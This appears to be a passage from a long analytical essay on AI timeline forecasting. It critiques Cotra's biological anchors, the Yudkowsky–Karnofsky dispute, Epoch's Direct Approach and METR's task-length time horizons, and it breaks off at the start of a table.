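Evolution was not a search for intelligence. Large brains use energy and slow an animal's growth, and in a dangerous environment most animals die before they benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems, and that the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers would also not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Cotra notes that the food supply set the size of natural populations, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that how many offspring an animal left depended heavily on luck.

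Nobody knows how large these reductions are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would lower the threshold from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The V100 graphics chip mentioned earlier performs 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes, so a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude can't be right if 10^41 is. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the other two thresholds nine years apart.

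Existing AI systems suggest that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did. If evolution's computation ran at 10^25 FLOP/s, AlphaStar's training run was equivalent to about a hundredth of a second of evolution, and a literal reading of the anchor implies that it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. The comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' advantage, because GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote and so benefited from much of what evolution had achieved without repeating the computation. Even with a generous allowance for that, the gap between seconds and hundreds of millions of years is very wide.

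Cotra agrees that developers could probably improve on evolution, but she kept her median at 10^41 and gave the distribution a long tail towards smaller values. She says she thought about this hypothesis least and may have undercounted by leaving out the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA in creatures with hardly any nervous system. She calls leaving the median unchanged "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below her highest estimate for training a brain-sized network, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that assumes developers search no better than nature.

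### Whether Earth was lucky

The argument so far assumes that a second search of the same size would succeed, which we can't infer from the first one's success. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the other, the path is so obstructed that only one in 10^1000 planets with life gets there. Anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would see that outcome in our own past in either case.

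An observation selection effect could raise the threshold without limit, because intelligent observers exist only where evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. If a search of 10^41 FLOP finds human-level intelligence with probability p, developers would need to run it 1/p times on average to succeed. A one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the threshold to 10^44 FLOP, and a chance of one in 10^1000 would make it meaningless.

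Some evidence is unaffected by the selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, and they share with us a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. In a set of lecture slides, Shulman points out that evolution reached this level of intelligence several times from that starting point, so doing so was probably not difficult. But the step from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a person might still have needed extraordinary luck. Or the luck might have come earlier, if the ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend.

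*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, applies a model from the economist Robin Hanson to the step from apes to humans. In the model, intelligence requires several "hard" steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to fall at roughly equal intervals, with about one more interval left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Earth has hundreds of millions of years left, so the step from apes to humans, which took only a few million, was probably not hard. A commenter adds that it could be hard only if there were about a hundred such steps, which doesn't fit the rest of the fossil record.

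Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil, a forecaster who worked with this model, that the correction for luck is at most six orders of magnitude. It is zero if everything that matters for general intelligence developed in the last ten million years. Luck at the origin of life wouldn't count either, because developers don't have to create life. Another comment on LessWrong argues that even real luck should count for less than its full odds, because running many searches side by side and keeping the winner achieves much less than one search run for many times as long. A reply was that if the universe is infinite, the number of searches has no limit, so discounting it doesn't help much.

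How worried to be that intelligence is hard to evolve also depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist, which favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that this settles the matter almost before one has looked at any biology, which some readers will find objectionable. On the rival self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and their number is not evidence by itself. The biology then matters, and Shulman and Bostrom find it consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it rules out many of the specific ways that could be true.

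Biological research may weaken the objection. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025), an article in *Nautilus*, describes work suggesting that the supposedly hard steps may have been less improbable than the physicist Brandon Carter's original argument implied.

### Counting energy instead of neurons

Ahuja and Schmidt looked for a way to avoid counting creatures. They began with another estimate of Erdil's, which treats the Earth as a computer with an energy budget. The planet takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, Landauer's principle lets a computer erase a bit for as little as 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget covers about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

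- two orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin;
- two or three, because a FLOP probably costs evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five, because physical systems work far less efficiently than the limit allows;
- two or three, because most sunlight plays no part in evolution.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, and 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought humans would provide a better exchange rate between energy and computation than a physical limit that no living thing comes near. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Counting the whole body's food energy, about 100 watts, lowers this to 10^13. The average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation, since the air absorbed much of the light and clouds and ice reflected more back into space. A human exchange rate should therefore overstate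 evolution's computation, which is appropriate for an upper bound.

Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP, based on the brain's rate, and about 2 × 10^40, based on the body's. They recommend the lower one, which is a fifth of Cotra's figure and brings the date forward by about 15 months if compute grows 3.6-fold a year. But this compares their maximum with her median. Their best guesses, 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, are more natural to compare with her median, and would bring the date forward by between five and a half and seven years.

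The method needs about as much judgment as the one it replaces. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which corresponds to 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's ratio of FLOP to joules. The published bound is about three million times smaller, which implies a further reduction, presumably for the sunlight that living things never used. That reduction has a larger effect than the switch away from Landauer's limit is meant to have by itself. The ratio also depends on the brain's FLOP/s, where Carlsmith's range extends two orders of magnitude in either direction. The method still leaves out the environment, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt, who did the work in about ten hours a week over two months, say that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

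### Upper bound or central guess

The figure of 10^41 is a poor central guess for how much computation developers will need, because it assumes that their methods are no better than natural selection. AlphaStar and GPT-4 suggest that those methods are enormously better at the things they can do. Cotra was sceptical of the figure and gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. One commenter on LessWrong thought its failure to explain the success of deep learning seriously undermined her whole report. The reply was that she offered it only as a limit on how much computation might be necessary, not as her main prediction.

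Evolution's computation works better as an upper limit, though a soft one. Cotra gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would take more computation than the evolution anchor, and assumed that in that case it wouldn't arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Her confidence depends on better search saving more computation than simulating the environment and allowing for Earth's luck would add. That seems likely, given how large the savings already look, but both amounts are guesses, and no calculation shows that 10^41 FLOP is enough.

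The upper limit affects the forecast for the next few years even if developers never approach it. Suppose a forecaster assumes only that the requirement lies between GPT-3's 10^23.5 FLOP and the evolution figure, and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. With the limit at 10^41, the requirement has a 29% chance of falling within the first five orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which 3.6-fold annual growth covers by 2029. Adding six orders of magnitude to the limit for luck lowers that chance to 21%. With Meandering Moose's limit of 10^60, it is 14%.

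## Training a brain-sized network, and weighting six anchors

Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor. For her three neural network anchors, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a network about as powerful as a brain, using the methods developers had in 2020. These estimates take only the network's size from biology and the rest from machine learning.

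### Size, data and horizon

Her formula multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much as a person does in one second (for text, three or four words). P is the number of parameters, and K P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

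Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She then estimated P from how often a network uses each parameter. In typical designs, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. A model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four, and react in about a quarter of a second. Each parameter would therefore take part in 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second, so P could be from 10^13 to 10^17. She chose 3 × 10^14, towards the low end, because developers would want fewer parameters to reduce the data they need. That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has, and slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

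The data requirement grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. In one of her examples K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. With those values, a brain-sized model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each one takes 8.8 hours of experience, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, the total is

$$10^{16} \times 3.2 \times 10^{4} \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{35}\ \text{FLOP}$$

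Cotra's own median for this horizon is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower, presumably because she used ranges for K and α instead of single values.

In this formula, the training requirement grows almost with the square of the brain's speed. A model that performs ten times as many operations also has about ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as much data, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation. Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain's speed therefore become about seven in the training requirement, which is equivalent to 13 years of growth at 3.6-fold per year.

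### Why the horizon is the largest uncertainty

The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence. For a model that has to learn to run a research programme, it might be years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and her full range runs to 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. Because the threshold is proportional to H, it varies by nine orders of magnitude across that range, which is equivalent to 16 years of growth at 3.6-fold per year. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and unlike the number of parameters, it can't be extrapolated from existing models.

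She divided the range, somewhat arbitrarily in her own view, into three parts of three orders of magnitude each:

- Short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds and a training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about nine hours and a requirement of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
- Long horizon: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year and a requirement of about 10^38 FLOP.

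Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, each a factor of ten closer to the middle.

The case for a short horizon is that much useful work comes in small pieces with quick feedback. Cotra's main example is customer service. A model could first learn English by predicting the next word, which gives feedback on every word, then learn from call transcripts and customers' ratings. The right answer to a customer usually depends on what the customer has just said, so the horizon is probably even shorter than a call. She thought this kind of training could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the paid work people do.

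Speeding up economic growth tenfold probably takes a model that can learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person. Standard training is much slower. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of training. Cotra doubted that researchers could fix this by hand, and expected them to need meta-learning, in which they train a model to be good at learning. Evolution did something similar, but an animal that learns slightly better shows its advantage only over months or years of life. If developers face the same delay, a single data point for meta-learning could take a year of experience.

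As a check, she estimated the compute needed to train a model to master a new video game as fast as a person. With a one-hour horizon and a network about a tenth of the size of a mouse's brain, she got 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (Her printed formula has 10^11 parameters, but the result matches the 3 × 10^9 she gives in the text.) Nobody had built such a model, as she would expect at that price. But this is weak support, because anyone who thought meta-learning was impossible with current methods would also have expected no such model.

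Developers could shorten the horizon in several ways. Human judges could reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults reward children for doing homework long before it pays off. Developers could also train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-horizon skills may need little training. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

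A real training run would mix tasks with different horizons, and the average horizon depends on the mixture. If only 1% of the data must be year-long tasks, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. This change in q moves the threshold by about five orders of magnitude, and nobody had measured q.

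Cotra at first leaned towards the view that long tasks would account for most of the training compute, but became very unsure. She reports that differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to.

### The genome as a parameter count

Evolution searched over genomes, which are tiny compared with the brains that grow from them. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-level 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but assumed only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte. She set the horizon between 1 and 32 years, about five on average, since the idea is to copy what evolution learned over generations. With one data point per parameter, this gives

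$$10^{16} \times 1.7 \times 10^{8} \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{33}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Her median is 3 × 10^33, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^33.

Taken literally, the anchor requires a very strange network, in which each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations a second, compared with at most 1,000 in the networks Cotra had considered. She doubted that researchers could find such a design in a few years, and noted that if one were easy to find, they would already be using it to save computation. She found it more plausible to keep an ordinary network and treat the genome as a measure of how many training examples have to be long.

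Either way, the video game test counts against it. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so a mouse-like learner would also need about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters' worth of long examples, and training one to master new games would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Several groups had tried meta-learning without getting that far. The similarity in DNA also suggests a problem that Cotra doesn't raise. If 750 megabytes can specify either animal, genome size is a poor guide to how much more a model must learn to reach human level than mouse level.

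### The weights and the combined forecast

Cotra asked which of the six anchors best describes the minimum computation needed. Her weights appear below in order of the computation each anchor requires. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
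| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | 100% |

Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's figures. The difference is easy to miss because both versions add up to 90%, but Cotra writes that the three anchors requiring the least compute total about 35%, which fits only the weights in the table. Epoch's weights raise the average requirement by only about 0.4 orders of magnitude, which delays the date by eight months at 3.6-fold growth.

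Cotra got the weights for the long-horizon and evolution anchors by subtraction. Besides setting the 10% reserve, she judged that there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's computation or less would be enough, which left 10% for evolution. She then assigned weights to the four anchors that require the least computation, which left 15% for the long horizon.

Her 80% affects the forecast far more than the mix-up over weights does. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, current methods, and no shortcuts to learning long tasks. But she could see how someone might give it or an anchor requiring less computation only a one-in-three chance. A forecaster who did so, and kept the 10% reserve, would have to put more than half the weight on evolution. The median of the combined distribution would then fall among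 the evolution anchor's values, several orders of magnitude higher, even though the evidence from biology and machine learning would be the same.

Cotra combined these requirements with her trends in prices, spending and algorithms. The result, in Epoch AI's summary, is about an 8% chance that the computation for transformative AI becomes affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Of the remaining 22 percentage points in 2100, she reserved ten for requirements above every anchor. The other 12 come from cases in which one of the anchors is right but the computation it calls for is still too expensive.

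Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, when a shortage of data, testing or regulatory approval could hold developers back even if they had enough computation. She thought they were too low for later in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found some other route to transformative AI.

### Whether the extremes cancel

In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responds to critics of the stranger anchors by arguing that these anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out. He says the estimates would barely change if one kept only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

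He is right about the median. The lifetime anchor is six and a half orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor, and the evolution anchor is the same distance above it. The short and long horizons are three and a half orders of magnitude below and above it. The weights also balance, with 35% below the medium horizon and 35% above it, counting the reserve. Without the reserve, the weighted average of the six medians is 10^34.5 FLOP, almost exactly the medium-horizon figure. At the 2.5-fold growth her assumptions imply, the simple formula reaches that figure in about 2048, close to the full model's 2052.

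But extreme anchors that offset each other in the median still widen the forecast's spread. Suppose each anchor is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year from GPT-3's level in 2020. The table compares the medium-horizon anchor alone with a mixture that gives 10% each to the lifetime and evolution anchors.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance by 2030 |
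|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon alone | 2035 | 2040 | 2044 | 0.3% |
| With 10% on each extreme | 2032 | 2040 | 2047 | 7% |

The median stays at 2040, while the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile grows from nine years to fifteen. The chance of arrival by 2030 rises more than twentyfold, and nearly all of that chance comes from the lifetime anchor. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for AI in the next few years would care about that chance at least as much as the median, so the choice of extremes matters a great deal to them.

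One critic also objects to using the balance as a defence. The critic imagines an economist whose forecast for next year's growth has a sensible middle, but whose low end depends on the second coming of Christ and whose high end depends on aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two ends balanced, a minister who learned where they came from would stop trusting the middle too. The comparison is harsh on the evolution anchor, since there is a reasonable argument for using it as an upper limit. But the critic is right that balance is no evidence for the middle estimate, because Cotra's weights were judgments and another forecaster's might not have balanced. Alexander himself concedes that the result may have been luck.

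Balance would not help with an error that the anchors share, either. All three neural network anchors use the same estimate of the brain's speed. If that estimate is ten times too high, they all fall by 1.8 orders of magnitude, while the lifetime and genome anchors fall by one. The weighted average falls by about 1.5, which moves the date more than two and a half years earlier, and no anchor rises to offset the drop.

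Alexander has another reason for preferring the middle anchor. He notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and he rules out the short-horizon anchor because this hasn't produced AGI. He thinks horizons of years are unlikely too, because most human projects take less time or can be split into shorter parts.

His point about splitting is a good argument against the long-horizon anchor. His point about seconds confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change helped. A model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. Under the short-horizon anchor, learning to do them takes a brain-sized training run of about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even at Alexander's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute had reached only about 10^30 FLOP by 2026, so the anchor had not yet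 been tested.

### Yudkowsky's case that the anchors carry no information

Yudkowsky had already rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Karnofsky answered him in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which quotes the dialogue at length. Yudkowsky's central argument has roughly these steps:

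1. A biological anchor is the amount of computation that some natural process used, such as a brain, a childhood or the whole of evolution.
2. People who build AGI will use computation in a completely different way, by inventing new kinds of program and having those programs learn.
3. When two processes use a resource in such different ways, the amount one of them used is no guide to the amount the other will need.
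4. So the anchors are no guide to how much computation AGI requires, or to when it will arrive.

To support the third step, he argues that nobody would expect AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He sees the same mistake in Moravec's forecast and in an estimate from about 2006 that put evolution's computation at 10^43 operations. Each later forecaster could identify what earlier ones had overlooked, such as the computation needed for training, but then trusted a new calculation of the same type.

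In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also claims that Cotra's dates are too late. He bases this on his own view of AI, not on the failure of the anchors. Someone could accept that the anchors are useless and still expect AGI in 2080.

### Bounding the date instead of pinpointing it

Karnofsky disputes the third step. He says he would take an estimate based on power seriously if the facts about power were like those about computation. For example, AI performance would have to improve steadily as power use rose, and AI would have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. There would also have to be no better quantity to measure. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions and power does not.

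He also needs less from the anchors than Yudkowsky supposes. If evolution found intelligence with a given amount of computation, and human engineers can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, then they will probably need no more. This holds even if the two processes have little in common, because it sets only an upper limit on the computation needed. The result is a soft upper bound on the date, since by the time the brute-force method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have used it or a cheaper one.

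Commenters on Karnofsky's post disagreed about the second step. One argued that evolution and human research explore such different paths that anyone using one to predict the other has to show a connection between them. Another replied that the two are connected because deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain. The dispute matters less for the three neural network anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, because Cotra estimated their data requirements from the networks engineers train.

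Yudkowsky's better objection to those anchors is that a bound holds only if the method works. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky calls the opposite view, for methods not too far from GPT's, "tentative and probably true", so the two simply have different expectations. Looking back in 2026, Alexander finds that the relation between scale and performance has mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. This counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion, but not decisively, since developers have also changed their methods. For example, they now let models compute for longer before answering, which some critics regard as the kind of change he had in mind.

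The bound also depends on data. One commenter doubted that developers would have suitable data and training environments by the time they had the computation. Cotra's 10% reserve doesn't cover this possibility, contrary to another commenter's reply. She defined the reserve as the chance that no anchor's computation would be enough even with the necessary data and environments, so a shortage of data would have to lower her probabilities further.

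Yudkowsky also finds the 2050 date suspicious in itself. He cites Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years away. Karnofsky answers that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely, and a line that a commenter fitted to them gave a date more than thirty years out. Leaving out forecasts for dates after 2100 brought the line closer to the rule. Karnofsky adds that people have drawn very different dates from Cotra's analysis. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

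These medians create a difficulty for Karnofsky's defence. If the calculation gives a soft upper bound, anyone who accepts it should expect transformative AI somewhat earlier than 2052, but Karnofsky expected it around 2060. He explains that he and Cotra both tend to push their dates later because an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra also weighed the possible obstacles against the other routes and decided to treat her dates as a rough central estimate, though she admitted that she was balancing many different considerations in her head.

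So moving from a bound to a median adds another judgment to the forecast, one that the six weights don't include. Karnofsky grants that people who expect AI soon for unrelated reasons will find no argument in the anchors for changing their minds.

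## Task length as the threshold

Cotra's thresholds are amounts of computation, so she had to guess how much of it a machine needs before it can do what people do. Since 2023, several forecasters have instead set thresholds for ability itself, measured by the length of a text that a model can pass off as human or of a job that it can finish. (This length has little to do with Cotra's effective horizon length.) Testers can track the trend by measuring each new model, but someone still has to decide what length to use as the threshold.

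### How long a text has to pass for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method, known as the Direct Approach, for estimating the training requirement without using biology. Their premise is that if a skilled judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. A model can also be that competent and still be distinguishable, as when a program plays Go very well in a style that gives it away. Imitating people may therefore be harder than matching their competence, so the method gives an upper bound on the training requirement.

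The calculation starts from prediction errors. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Any loss beyond that is the model's own error. This error equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a machine wrote the text. If developers halve the error, the judge has to read twice as much to be 90% sure.

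Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data. Barnett and Besiroglu used one that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the unavoidable loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens, while α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If developers split their compute between parameters and data in the best way, the error falls as compute to the power αβ/(α+β), or about 0.154. Inverting this gives

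$$\text{compute} \propto (\text{length of text})^{6.5}$$

A model needs about 90 times the compute to keep up the imitation for twice as long, and about three million times the compute to keep it up for ten times as long.

With an exponent that large, the forecast depends almost entirely on the length chosen. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which used the idea to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, took the length from a poll of Epoch staff. They anchored their answers to scientific papers, because an AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The poll's median was about 21,000 tokens, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000.

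That range spans 13 orders of magnitude of compute, or 24 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. A human judge also needs more text than an ideal one, by a factor of 53 in Epoch's median guess. With that figure, the range runs from roughly 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, the same distance as between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Even raising the task length from one paper to the poll's median of about four adds nearly four orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that guessing the right length "remains extremely speculative".

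They explain better than Cotra how the guess could be improved. Researchers could time volunteers telling human from machine text, which would narrow the estimate of how slow real judges are. They could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare its predictions with the compute that was needed to master those games. Chess is also a guide to choosing a sensible length. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to spot the machine, and nearly all games end sooner, the machine probably plays at about grandmaster level.

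Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7. A requirement of 10^39 becomes 10^35. This adjustment is another judgment about the threshold. The resulting median is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's original default settings gave a median of 2036. The poll on text length didn't change between the two estimates, so the seven-year difference came from faster assumed growth and the treatment of the upper bound.

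The same post puts forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. Perhaps they hadn't worked out what their inputs implied, but it seems at least as likely that they didn't believe AI able to write a few papers' worth of convincing text would transform an economy.

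### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related work. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

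They had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Then each model tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's record:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls with length (it is unrelated to the β in the scaling law). When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

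GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), if a model can do a task with 50% success now, a model will do it with 80% success about two doublings, or 14 months, later. A threshold such as "a one-month task" therefore doesn't fix a date unless it includes a success rate.

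METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. An AI with a 50% horizon of a given length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only work that people can't easily divide, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one.

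### Why a month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to 167 hours, one month of full-time work, for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month to do a task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up a company's background knowledge as they do.

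Neither reason determines the number very precisely. The METR researchers acknowledge that Ngo was writing about AI that matches people across all kinds of work, while they tested only software and research tasks. Their evidence on new employees is that settling in takes anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, so it could also have supported a threshold of 2,000 hours.

The paper's central date is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (It gives the later end as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another, but only mid-2030 fits a two-year width.) The interval reflects noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but holds the threshold fixed at 167 hours. Raising the threshold to a work-year adds 3.6 doublings, which at the measured rate would delay the date by just over two years, about the full width of the interval.

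A more cautious practice is to report several task lengths at once. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It gives the date for each length if the trend continues, without claiming that customers would drop their software suppliers on any of those dates. This avoids choosing a threshold, but it leaves open which task length would lead customers to leave, which most readers would want to know.

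### Test tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can score the results. Most paid work has neither feature and also depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a particular code base.

Kwa and colleagues measured part of this difference using real problems from METR's own software. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the problems as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So a task that METR rates at ten hours may take somebody who knows the code between half an hour and two hours. That gap is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Familiarity probably matters less for long projects, because a newcomer has time to learn.

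METR also scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same pace on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. If that pattern holds, messiness delays the forecast date by a fixed amount, and a forecaster can allow for it by raising the threshold. The pattern may well not hold, because even the messier tasks could be scored automatically. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

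The horizon also varies by field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and says that an eight-hour horizon on its tasks wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. A single task length in software is therefore of little use for forecasting general automation. Forecasting automated coding is easier, because the trend at least measures software work.

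### What length would replace a coding staff

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them, on 5% of its computing budget. Lifland and Jurkovic handled speed and cost separately, and asked what 80% time horizon the coding skill alone required.

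Eli Lifland thought that an AI able to do real six-month coding jobs fairly consistently should be able to automate large projects, and that anything under a week was very unlikely to be enough. He then converted the six months into the equivalent on METR's tasks, which are an easier test. To allow for poor feedback in real projects, and for the fact that METR's human testers weren't the best in the world and didn't know the code, he multiplied the figure by 20, which gave ten years.

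Nikola Jurkovic put the required task length at about a month and a half. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks often failed, and by the same measure their horizon was only about 90 minutes. He thought AI might beat humans at many coding tasks once its horizon reached that length, and that with a one-month horizon it would likely be able to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from human colleagues. The 90-minute possibility now looks weak, because the best models have passed 90 minutes even at 80% success and AI companies still employ programmers.

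| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Required 80% horizon (working time) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
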